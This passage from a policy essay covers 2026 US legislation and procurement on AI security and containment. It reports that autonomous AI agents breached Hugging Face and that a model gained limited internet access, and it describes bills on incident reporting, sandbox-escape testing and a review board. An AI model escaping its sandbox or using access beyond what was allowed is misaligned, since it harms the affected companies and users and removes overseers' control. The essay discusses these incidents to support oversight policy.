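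That is the most likely way for the proposal to become law, but Congress had not finished the defense bill by November 2. On that date, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that other industries were trying to add their own provisions. The House may also prefer something weaker. In June, Representative Ronny Jackson proposed the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which covers insider threats at AI contractors but offers only guidance and states that no company has to follow it.

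### Escapes and private arrangements

In the summer of 2026, autonomous AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, in an incident involving OpenAI's models. Developers usually test such agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what they can do. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to a civilian AI bill after the incident. OpenAI stopped some training in September when another model gained limited internet access.

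The Banks and Gillibrand bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the hack to the Pentagon, because the bill covers autonomous behavior by a supplier's models as well as faults on military networks. That seems right, since the department may run the same model or a closely related one. But a report within seven days would only have limited the damage. SUBSAFE would be a better guide to prevention, because its auditors look for weak joints before a submarine dives.

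The White House responded mainly in private. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, from Representative Lieu's office, describes White House clampdowns on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials were working with companies on secret safety measures, and that the companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. In a letter that month, five Democratic senators objected to the secrecy, unpredictable decisions and unclear standards for judging a model's risk (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

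If Tucker is right about the companies' motive, federal buying can prompt companies to offer safety measures without any contract clause, which counts in favor of procurement. Private talks can also move faster than legislation and cover secrets that would help attackers. But the companies also had strong reasons to improve containment after a public hack, so it's hard to say how much of the work federal buying caused. A private promise may also lapse when the officials who obtained it leave. Much of SUBSAFE's detail is restricted too, but every shipyard and auditor has the same written requirements.

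Several members of Congress want firmer rules. Lawmakers demanded legislation in September after the Hugging Face breaches (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). Johnson (2026) reported in October that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wanted mandatory standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape a sandbox (*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The civilian FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

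A bipartisan proposal from November would create an outside review board to investigate cyber and AI incidents, and would add safeguards for the government's own AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). After Jutland, the Royal Navy investigated the loss of its own battlecruisers, whose crews it had allowed to stack cordite, and the investigating officers never agreed on the cause. The board could do better if the law gave it access to both the department's classified systems and the developers' records.
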